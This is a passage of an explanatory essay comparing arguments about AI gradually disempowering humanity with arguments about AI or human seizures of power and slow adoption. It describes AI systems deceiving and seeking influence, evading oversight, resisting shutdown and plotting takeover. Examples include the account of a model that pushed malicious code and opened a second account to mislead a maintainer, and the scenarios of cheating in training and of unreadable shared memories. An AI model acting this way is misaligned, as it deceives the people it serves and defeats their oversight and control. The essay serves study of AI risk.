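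So an attempt to fix one system may put more strain on another. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state that redistributes the wealth from AI. Suppose most jobs have gone and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a generous income. Households have money again, and businesses compete for it. But households now depend on a single government that doesn't need their work, instead of on thousands of employers who did. That government also relies on a few companies for its revenue, so it can hardly ignore their wishes.

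The payments therefore make citizens' control of the state more important just as the state needs them less. Citizens might protect the payments by building a political culture in which no party dares to cut them. But then their income would depend on public opinion, which AI systems run by the government and the companies would help shape.

Duvenaud adds that if the total were fixed, citizens competing for larger payments would resemble "a bunch of baby birds cheeping", because each could gain only at others' expense. He concedes that they could all gain by persuading the government to increase the total.

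Kulveit calls it a "shell game" when people move the problem from one field to another. One reader of his follow-up essay explained that specialists in each field assume the solution lies in some other field, which they know less well. For example, an economist may leave the problem to politics, while a political scientist leaves it to culture.

But when a problem moves from one system to another, people may still solve it there. Whether drift keeps growing depends on how fast people correct it and how fast it spreads. Suppose the economy and the state have each drifted a distance *D* from what people want. Each year, people correct a fraction *a* of the drift in each system, while each system adds a fraction *b* of the other's drift to its own. After one year, the drift in each is *D*(1 − *a* + *b*). If people correct 10% and 5% spreads, the drift halves in about 14 years. With those two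 rates swapped, it doubles in about the same time.

In these terms, Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will slow correction and speed up the spread. Their reasons for expecting faster spread are fairly convincing, but they say less about how people would respond, and Jedlička criticises this omission.

### What came from Christiano and the production web

Much of this had appeared in two earlier accounts. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described how AI could go badly wrong without a sudden attack by a single malicious machine. The first half concerns AI that pursues easily measured targets. Through trial and error, AI becomes extremely good at reducing the number of reported crimes, but not necessarily at preventing crime. Law enforcement systems learn to suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Investors who want to improve the world are manipulated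 by their advisers into thinking they have. Human reasoning gradually loses its power to steer society, yet "people really will be getting richer for a while", and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while this helps them gain influence, and stop once a war or cyberattack has left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. People could also lose control quietly. For example, a general might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

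The other account is the "production web", a story in a 2023 survey of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Managers adopt software that recommends profitable decisions, and soon they let it run their companies. Companies that keep human staff can't match the prices of fully automated ones. Automated firms in construction, transport, manufacturing and other industries trade more and more with one another, until they can make everything they need and no longer have to sell anything to people. As they keep growing, they use up or destroy things that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and eventually people can't survive.

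Both accounts contain the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They drop Christiano's assumption that people have failed to make AI do what they intended. In their argument, no AI needs to seek power or disobey its owner. The production web had already shown how competition between companies could cause much of the damage without power-seeking machines. Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation of why people have been fairly safe until now, and extend the argument from companies to states and cultures.

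The difference between Christiano's assumption and theirs can be small. If the police chief in his example only wants better figures, a system that suppresses complaints is doing what its owner asked.

### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and people need substantial resources to flourish. This is the weakest step in their argument. Losing influence doesn't in itself kill anyone, and a small share of a huge economy can still be a lot. If people's share of the world's income fell from 100% to 0.1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, their total income would stay the same. If prices also stayed the same, they could buy as many factory-made goods as they do now.

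Land is different, because economic growth doesn't create more of it. If all land were available to rent at the same price per square metre, and everyone spent the same fraction of their income on it, each group's share of the land would equal its share of total income. People with 0.1% of income would get 0.1% of the land, however much the economy grew. The world has about 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land, and 0.1% of that is roughly the area of Greece, or 16 square metres each for 8 billion people. If people spent ten times as large a fraction of their income on land as other bidders did, they would get about 160 square metres each, still too little to feed a person by ordinary farming.

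But people and their governments own nearly all the world's land, and owners don't have to outbid anyone to keep it. Rising rents would make them rich. They would be in danger only if they sold the land, couldn't pay the taxes on it or lived under a state that stopped protecting their ownership. New ways of making food could also reduce the land they needed. So people would go extinct this way only if governments failed them badly and the economy no longer needed them.

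Duvenaud's own account has the same structure. He told Wiblin that people might live comfortably in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. The danger would come later, when land or energy became scarce. A family living on an acre might then seem "criminally decadent" to everyone else, since the same resources could support millions of virtual beings whom the wider culture considered more deserving. But he admitted he didn't have a "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small income forever.

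People could also lose control long before anyone died. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who estimated that an irreversible loss of control might be one to five years away, while extinction might take 10 to 20 because robots are harder to build than software. In between, people might still be comfortable and hold every official post. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence, but adds that depending on AI doesn't necessarily disempower them.

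### How would the most powerful people lose?

Critics find it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If they had truthful, superintelligent assistants, they would learn that they were about to lose everything. They would also be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make it easier to cooperate. The post asks what could lead Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies to compete until none of them had any power. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems fought, then take control of whatever those systems had won. Without an explanation of how these leaders would lose power, the argument seems to predict that power will be concentrated, not that everyone will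 be disempowered.

A reader of Kulveit's follow-up essay also asked for more detail. The original paper has small examples of each mechanism, but this reader wanted a full scenario describing what the state might look like in five years and what cheap intellectual labour would do to democracy.

In that essay, Kulveit replies that critics picture a superintelligence that works for them personally, but that long before it exists, weaker AI systems will have spread through companies and ministries, made people less relevant and changed the incentives in those institutions. The same institutions will build the most advanced systems, which will probably serve them. A president might find that the government's AI served the government rather than the president. Society would have to be radically restructured before individuals could have powerful AI of their own.

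In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the six authors writes that even loyal assistants would not necessarily solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. The author is "not certain about this" and says it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

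Duvenaud gives the example of kings, who once had absolute power and are now figureheads. This shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is weaker evidence that everyone could lose power, because the power the English monarchy lost went to other people. The monarchy also didn't just lose power gradually, since Charles I was beheaded in 1649 and James II fled in 1688.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, contains the most detailed story in which everyone loses. It describes about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. The most competitive AI systems don't seek power, but they sometimes pursue pointless goals of their own. People who profit from these systems adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that AI preferences deserve respect or that the distant future doesn't matter.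 They choose assistants that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. A sensible minority invests its money to keep some control, but it has to use the same flawed AI and gradually shrinks.

No small elite forms in this story, so it avoids the problem of the powerful few. But its AI systems are somewhat misaligned, so it doesn't support the boldest claim by Kulveit and colleagues, that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

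Duvenaud doesn't expect the process to run its full course either. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%. But he told Wiblin that in the most likely future, people become partly disempowered and then fail to align AI, or a much faster takeover happens. Kulveit also accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't come first, and adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely.

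## The view that seizure of power is the greater danger

Some researchers share Kulveit and colleagues' alarm about advanced AI but expect people to lose power because an AI system with its own goals, or a small group of people who control AI, seizes it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues for this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post he calls very rough and spent only a couple of days on. He also co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, so he probably knows more about seizures of power than about the gradual disempowerment he is criticising as a theory.

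Davidson sets three conditions for treating gradual disempowerment as a danger in its own right. A scenario should work even if AI systems are aligned, end with everyone losing power, and be about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. He has not heard one that meets all three. He counts scenarios with misaligned AI as part of the misalignment problem, and those in which a few people keep their power as power concentration.

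Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Replying under the post, Kulveit agrees that aligned AI would prevent the problem only if the word means something very demanding, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He thinks people could still lose control to AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson disagrees. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants its assistant to be both honest and popular, and the assistant learns to leave out bad news. Sales rise and the developer approves. Kulveit could call this assistant aligned and Davidson could call it misaligned, even though both might expect it to do the same harm.

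### Takeover by AI

Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described people slowly losing control to AI, now thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said so at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he regards a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did.

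He has also described how AI might seize power. In the version that Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, AI agents inside a company gain control of it and copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the systems that run on the internet and overthrow the US government.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a scenario in which an AI takeover begins with cheating. Developers reward AI systems for high scores in training, and the systems sometimes get them dishonestly. Developers train against the cheating they notice, so the cheating they miss survives. Meanwhile, AI does more of the work of building the next AI, and people understand less of that work. Eventually some very capable systems, told to produce a better model, find it easier to fool or overpower the company than to do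 the job.

Greenblatt gave a small example of such deceit. In a security test, Anthropic's model Mythos offered a public software project an update containing malicious code. When the project's maintainer objected, the model opened a second account and used it to insist that the code was harmless. The maintainer still refused. This is good evidence that an AI system may deceive people to finish a task, but a takeover would require far more skill and many systems acting together. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that systems from rival companies would all join in. Greenblatt answered that they have partly shared origins, might come to share memories that people can't read, and could take the opportunity once one of them began.

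His story is also partly gradual. People first hand over AI research because the machines are faster, and they lose the ability to check it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same kind of transfer.

### Takeover by people with AI

*AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. AI that surpassed top experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking could free plotters from relying on soldiers and civil servants.

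Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country now needs many willing helpers, which limits "how crazy your project can be". An AI workforce would remove that limit, and its owner could expand the workforce by buying more computers. Someone might also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve a government or company while really obeying one person.

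Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated without a coup. In the future United States she describes, elections continue, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose candidates. The winners approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the best payments, and they do so happily because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

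She treats deliberate power grabs, economic change and people's weakening grasp of events as parts of one problem, because each makes the others worse. When Qureshi pressed her, she said she worried more about powerful people deliberately seeking control than about impersonal forces, although she was confused about where to draw the line between the two. In *New 80k problem profile*, she says she wishes the relative importance of power grabs and gradual disempowerment were better understood.

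A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it might not give them the power.

### Waiting to see what happens

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a seizure of power because people can respond to it as it appears. By the time a coup or an AI takeover is obvious, it may be too late to stop, and the plotters or machines will fight back. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to learn how it works, and they could use better AI to help them. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on it until later.

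Christiano's warnings support the claim that people must prepare for a seizure in advance. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if developers later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their work and race ahead. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his concern that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the machines, the government or the technology companies were to blame.

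But Davidson's argument assumes that people will still be able to act once they understand the problem. If a company replaces a tenth of its staff each year, a strike could stop the replacements in the first year but would barely slow them in the ninth. As with a seizure of power, the best time to respond might be while the evidence is still unclear.

A seizure of power might also give plenty of warning. Patel suggested that if an AI killed 1,000 people to raise quarterly profits, society would insist on solving the problem before developing AI further. Greenblatt could imagine the United States and China continuing anyway, because they were racing each other and the incidents had become rarer, though more severe. If governments could ignore deaths on that scale, they could easily ignore a slow decline in voters' influence.

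### Half-aligned AI

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems don't seek power but persistently fail to serve people well. He doubts this would last, because during the decline people would set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If these systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make more. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work while pretending to be loyal, and people would face the ordinary danger of a takeover.

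He allows for a case in between, in which the systems care only about their scores and so neither help with alignment nor hide their failure to help. He thinks people would probably notice the failure.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the fault could persist even after researchers had solved alignment. Safer AI may perform much worse, and a company that uses it will then lose to a rival that doesn't. More research would help only if it made that loss of performance small. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if alignment is mainly a scientific problem that someone has to solve only once, and much weaker if every company that applies the solution has to keep accepting worse performance.

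### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tries to make the gradual argument as strong as he can. In his story, about 20 AI companies compete, and anyone who wants to keep up must use AI systems that take more than 99% of the proceeds for pointless projects of their own. He suggests three reasons why the people in charge don't agree to stop. There would be hundreds of them, including officials, executives and owners. None would expect to die, since the loss would mostly be resources in space that humanity never got to use. Many would consider their rivals too wicked to deal with, even when a deal would benefit both sides.

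They would also have trouble checking that others kept their promises. Suppose two countries want a treaty on AI, and the first asks its own AI to inspect the second country's systems for hidden instructions. The second country refuses, because the inspecting AI might take secrets home. The second country can't rule this out without inspecting that AI first, and the first country won't allow that for the same reason.

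Davidson finds the story coherent but doubts that people's values would change so much. Davidson reasons that cultures often change radically because older generations die, and in this future those generations might live on. A reader replied that most old people lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch, and that AI would cause nearly everyone to lose influence in the same way.

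He then considers the harder case, in which researchers have solved alignment. Companies know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery, and truthful AI would make the companies look bad. The companies deceive themselves about this, so even their own leaders get no honest warnings. A few people insist on the truth and invest wisely, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth, and they are outvoted if humanity votes on how to use the resources of space.

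Davidson found this "more convincing than I expected". He still thinks it unlikely, because AI must be truthful on subjects where people can check its claims, and that honesty might spread to other subjects. But he concedes that solving alignment wouldn't guarantee people's control over their future.

### What the probabilities count

Davidson puts the chance that everyone loses power despite aligned AI at a tenth of the chance of the rival dangers. If the rival dangers had a 30% chance, for example, this one would have a 3% chance. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a danger doesn't need to match the worst alternatives to deserve attention, and Davidson agreed to qualify his wording. A 3% chance that humanity permanently loses control would deserve attention.

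Other researchers have given probabilities for related events. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He gave a three-year figure in his lecture. Greenblatt gave an estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported one from Hinton. Duvenaud's estimate covers a much wider range of bad outcomes.

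| Person | Estimate | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Three years from November 2026 |
| Greenblatt | 35–40% | AI takeover by any route | By 2040 |
| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Human extinction | None given |
| Duvenaud | 70–80% | Destruction of much of what humanity values | By 2100 |
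| Davidson | A tenth as likely as the rival dangers | Everyone losing power despite aligned AI | None given |

These figures don't show that a sudden seizure is more likely than a gradual loss. Christiano defines a takeover by its outcome, so a slow handover would count if it left unstoppable AI systems pursuing their own goals. Greenblatt's figure also includes slow routes. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of a coup by people. Duvenaud's figure includes fast and slow disasters.

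Christiano's numbers also depend on how soon superintelligence arrives. He told Patel that if developers didn't slow down, there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and the risk of takeover was significantly more than 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over, this implies a risk of more than 30% once one exists. Someone who accepted that figure but expected superintelligence in 2040 would give a far lower number for the next three years.

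A slow danger can also seem unlikely only because a fast one may come first. Suppose that gradual disempowerment is certain to be complete after 20 years if nothing interrupts it, but that each year carries a 10% chance of a seizure of power. The chance of getting through 20 years without a seizure is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a seizure would be about seven times as likely as gradual disempowerment. If the chance each year were 2%, gradual disempowerment would be twice as likely as a seizure.

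Davidson's ratio is based instead on his doubt that the gradual process would reach everyone. But given the arithmetic, someone could find the gradual argument entirely convincing and still worry more about a coup.

### If a few people keep power

Davidson finds the gradual argument much more persuasive when it ends with a small elite in charge. In that version, markets and cultural change would take power away from most people without anyone needing to plan it, while those who owned capital or controlled AI kept theirs. He thinks the mechanism would differ from a coup but the result would be similar, so he accepts much of what Kulveit and colleagues predict for ordinary people. His objection counts against their claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it supports the claim that nearly everyone would.

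For someone without power, it might make little difference whether ten people or none made the decisions. The difference matters more for the long-term future, because human rulers might be generous or change their minds.

But such rule could last a very long time. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because they had rivals. A single world power would have none, and several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world's resources among them.

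The elite might also be unable to keep its power. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the state rather than its leaders. He argues that if it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the loss of power coming and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

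One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that some leaders would give up their power knowingly. They might accept a bargain in which they were rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI took full control of whatever they owned. Each leader who accepted would gain an immediate advantage, and the others would have to do the same or fall behind. Leaders who cared about the distant future could still agree to refuse, but they would have to settle how to share the benefits, and no division is obviously right.

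The choice of remedy depends partly on whom people fear most. Inspectors who search AI systems for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But Hadshar notes that a well-meaning company might have hidden such a loyalty so that it could switch off its systems if a president tried to misuse them. Government oversight of AI companies would restrain the companies but give officials more power to abuse. Keeping people in important jobs would guard against both a coup and a gradual loss of influence, because anyone in power would still need their cooperation.

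## The view that slow adoption and resistance will protect people

If the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right, people may keep important jobs without anyone planning it. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but stayed under human control. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they think a growing share of people's work will be controlling it. They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

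### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI affects society only when someone puts it to use. A model that could run a hospital has no power over patients until a hospital connects it to the records, lets it decide on treatment and accepts the legal liability. Managers, doctors, insurers and regulators can each refuse to allow this. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish identifies this claim as the main point of disagreement with people who fear superintelligence. They tend to assume that more capable systems will inevitably become more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether they do depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

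In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan divided the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early adopters try the products, and organisations rebuild their work around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners first swapped the steam engine for an electric one and changed nothing else, which didn't work. It took them 40 years to learn that they could arrange the machines along an assembly line, because electricity could bring power to any part of the building.

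Unreliability also slows adoption. If an AI agent succeeds at 70% of tasks, a company needs to know whether it always succeeds at the same tasks, so that the company can hand those over, or fails at random. The tests that Narayanan's team examined didn't distinguish these cases. The team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only 5 to 10 percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

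Even a reliable system might replace few people if it did only part of their job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the coding time to nothing, a 12-week project would still take eight weeks. He compares the professional of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. He adds that there are more radiologists now than a decade ago, when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the profession would almost disappear within five years.

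Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will leave human ability far behind, because they think people are limited mainly by their knowledge and tools, and AI is one of those tools. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view of superintelligence and their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The writer Scott Alexander argues that people are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability, because human brains evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss his reply in a later guide on their AI as Normal Technology website.

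Chess is an example of what can happen when people fall far short of the best possible performance. For some years a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today the human adds little. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far ahead of people in chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like it.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

The same guide concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, building better successors without people. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who predicted in 1965 that it would cause an "intelligence explosion".

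The most detailed evidence on how close this might be is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark figure was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

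AI still seems weak at inventing new techniques, an important part of research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

These findings concern how fast AI improves, not how fast organisations adopt it, so they don't directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but they make it less safe to assume that institutions will have time to adapt. If organisations need 20 years to rebuild their work around AI, and progress continues at 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI will advance in that time as far as it would have in 38 years at the earlier rate. Factory owners could take 40 years to adapt to the electric motor partly because it kept doing the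 same job. An organisation that spent a decade training its staff to supervise AI might find that AI could by then do the supervising better.

The forecast that people will direct and check AI also depends on pace, because they can only direct work they understand. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan calls the human bottleneck in AI research "a good thing", since it keeps people in control. He thinks they could lose that control if AI improved itself in a closed loop, and considers that process a better target for regulation than superintelligence. Checking may already be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

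Other parts of the case would still hold if progress were much faster. Medical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the scientist is, and a hospital can refuse to use even the best model. But a hospital that refuses gives up more as the model improves, especially if competing hospitals adopt it.

### Losing control slowly

If adoption takes decades, people will have longer to respond, but they could still lose their influence by the end. *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI's gradual arrival doesn't show that it will resemble earlier technologies. A company could take 30 years to hand its decisions to AI and still be unable to take them back.

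Narayanan recognises this danger. He warns researchers against automating peer review because that would give AI control over the direction of science. He says that treating AI agents as black boxes will lead people to give up control gradually. He argues that a future in which AI owned and ran companies would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned.

So he agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that obedient AI isn't enough to keep people in charge. They expect competition to push companies and states into handing over control anyway. He thinks people can prevent this through policy and politics, though he says it will be hard, so his optimism depends on people resisting.

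### A society that fights back

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks slow adoption and resistance will protect people. He objects mainly that people are onlookers in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

Jedlička's complaint is slightly too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider voters who tax AI companies and customers who boycott them, but they expect AI to weaken these checks. He acknowledges that they also mention revolution and assume that automated security forces could contain it. His main contribution is to describe how people might react.

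People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, Jedlička argues that it matters less whether AI caused lay-offs than whether the public thinks it did. Narayanan says his team looked at companies that blamed AI for lay-offs, and all of them were under financial pressure and found AI a convenient excuse. Such companies may be turning the public against AI over job losses it didn't cause.

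These beliefs can lead to organised action on both sides. People who lose their work or independence may form a movement against AI, while those whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry defend it. Jedlička thinks displaced workers might organise better than in the past, because many will be highly skilled professionals.

Early choices can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence. In 1846 the British Parliament chose a standard from incompatible railway gauges, and most of the country's trains still use it. Decisions about AI, such as whether people may download a powerful model or must use it through its owner's website, might last as long. Path dependence could protect people if an early law reserved certain decisions for humans, but it could also make an early dependence on AI permanent.

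Political systems will respond differently too. Jedlička expects the European Union's worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to shape AI in ways that the largely voluntary American approach does not. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". If even one large country kept people in charge, others could learn from it. But that country would have to withstand competition from the rest, which is why Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably control the process.

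Personal relationships with AI could lead people to support it or to resist it. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up attached to AI may defend it politically. Others may feel what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that has been threatened or taken away, and rebel against machines that tell them how to live.

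Attachment, path dependence and a powerful pro-AI movement could all speed up disempowerment, so these mechanisms don't show that people will be safe, and Jedlička doesn't claim that they do. His account is hard to test because he doesn't specify when one mechanism would outweigh another.

### A break caused by expectation

People often use "technological singularity" for the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting that point to arrive. The reaction must be strong enough to redirect how people build, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify.

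Imagine that leading scientists announce that superintelligence is two years away. Unions call a general strike, and frightened voters elect a new government that closes the largest data centres. Superintelligence doesn't arrive, even though the scientists' prediction would have been correct if nobody had acted on it.

Jedlička accepts that anticipation can speed up AI as well as slow it down. Narayanan says many people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace them have decided to get rich first, to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass". A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence may rush to build its own. Jedlička also says that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades.

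### What earlier resistance achieved

Jedlička uses two English revolts to show that people rarely accept disruptive machines quietly. From 1811 the Luddites, skilled textile workers, broke machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the industry went on mechanising. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose book Jedlička cites, found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

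The farm labourers delayed threshing machines considerably, while the Luddites achieved much less. Neither group stopped mechanisation for good, and steam-powered threshing spread later in the century. But over the next hundred years British workers won legal unions, shorter hours and the vote. These gains changed the conditions under which people lived with machines, and those conditions matter more for disempowerment than whether the machines arrived.

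Jacobin's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that early mechanisation took skills away from craftspeople and concentrated control over production even while employment grew. The growing number of radiologists is only weak evidence that people will stay in control, because a profession can expand while its members make fewer of the important decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this history and still expect resistance to fail in future. On their account, it has worked when people could withhold something their opponents needed, such as factory work or a soldier's willingness to shoot. In 1986 about 6,000 newspaper printers went on strike against Rupert Murdoch's company in London, which had secretly prepared a computerised plant in Wapping that could print without them. The papers kept appearing, and the strike collapsed after about a year.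 American film and television writers, whom the studios still needed, did better in 2023. Their 148-day strike won limits on AI, including a rule that studios can't require them to use it.

People have also restricted technologies without refusing to work. German campaigners opposed nuclear power for decades through protests, courts and elections, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. This counts against the view that only workers whose labour is needed can restrict a technology. But Germany had other sources of electricity, whereas a country that gave up AI might fall behind in almost everything. The German government also depended on its citizens for taxes and work throughout the campaign.

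In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. When METR published its assessment in November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the news in the context of demands to slow down. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, union bargaining and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, but judges current protests too small to halt its spread. Narayanan warned his fellow researchers that the political backlash would grow stronger if they simply let AI take over their own work.

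The idea of a social singularity is most useful here, because people can react to superintelligence before it arrives. Programmers, nurses and soldiers could cause enormous disruption today by refusing to work. If fear of superintelligence moved them to act now, they might win protections they couldn't win after AI had replaced them. But they would have to act on a forecast, while most of them still had jobs and many found AI useful.

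### Does the word "superhuman" do harm?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the way people talk about AI is already making them value themselves less. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2023 how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. Bengio asked in reply whether she didn't think the brain was a machine. She could accept that brains might compute in some way, but was shocked that he at first wouldn't grant that human intelligence was more than completing tasks.

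Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work". Vallor objects that these definitions leave out everything people do that has no correct answer or market price, such as playing with a child. Nobody calls a rocket superhuman for flying faster than any person. Superman deserves the word because he also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than we do. Vallor argues that once people describe themselves as slow task machines, they accept the arrival of superhuman AI as inevitable.

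This doesn't make displacement less likely. A company choosing between an accountant and a machine may not care whether the machine can grieve, and warnings about superintelligence depend only on the claim that it would do intellectual work better. But Vallor challenges the idea that institutions must value people for their output. She credits labour and human rights movements with defending other standards, such as dignity and justice, for several hundred years. Some of those movements could also call strikes, so their success doesn't show that appeals to dignity would be enough without strikes.

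According to the philosopher Albert Borgmann, the microwave oven helped revive cooking as a skilled and sociable activity. Vallor hopes that AI will similarly remind people what they value. People who cook for pleasure lose only a little time by not using a microwave, but a company that preferred human judgement for similar reasons could lose its customers to a rival that used AI.

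## Whether rule or replacement by benevolent machines would be bad

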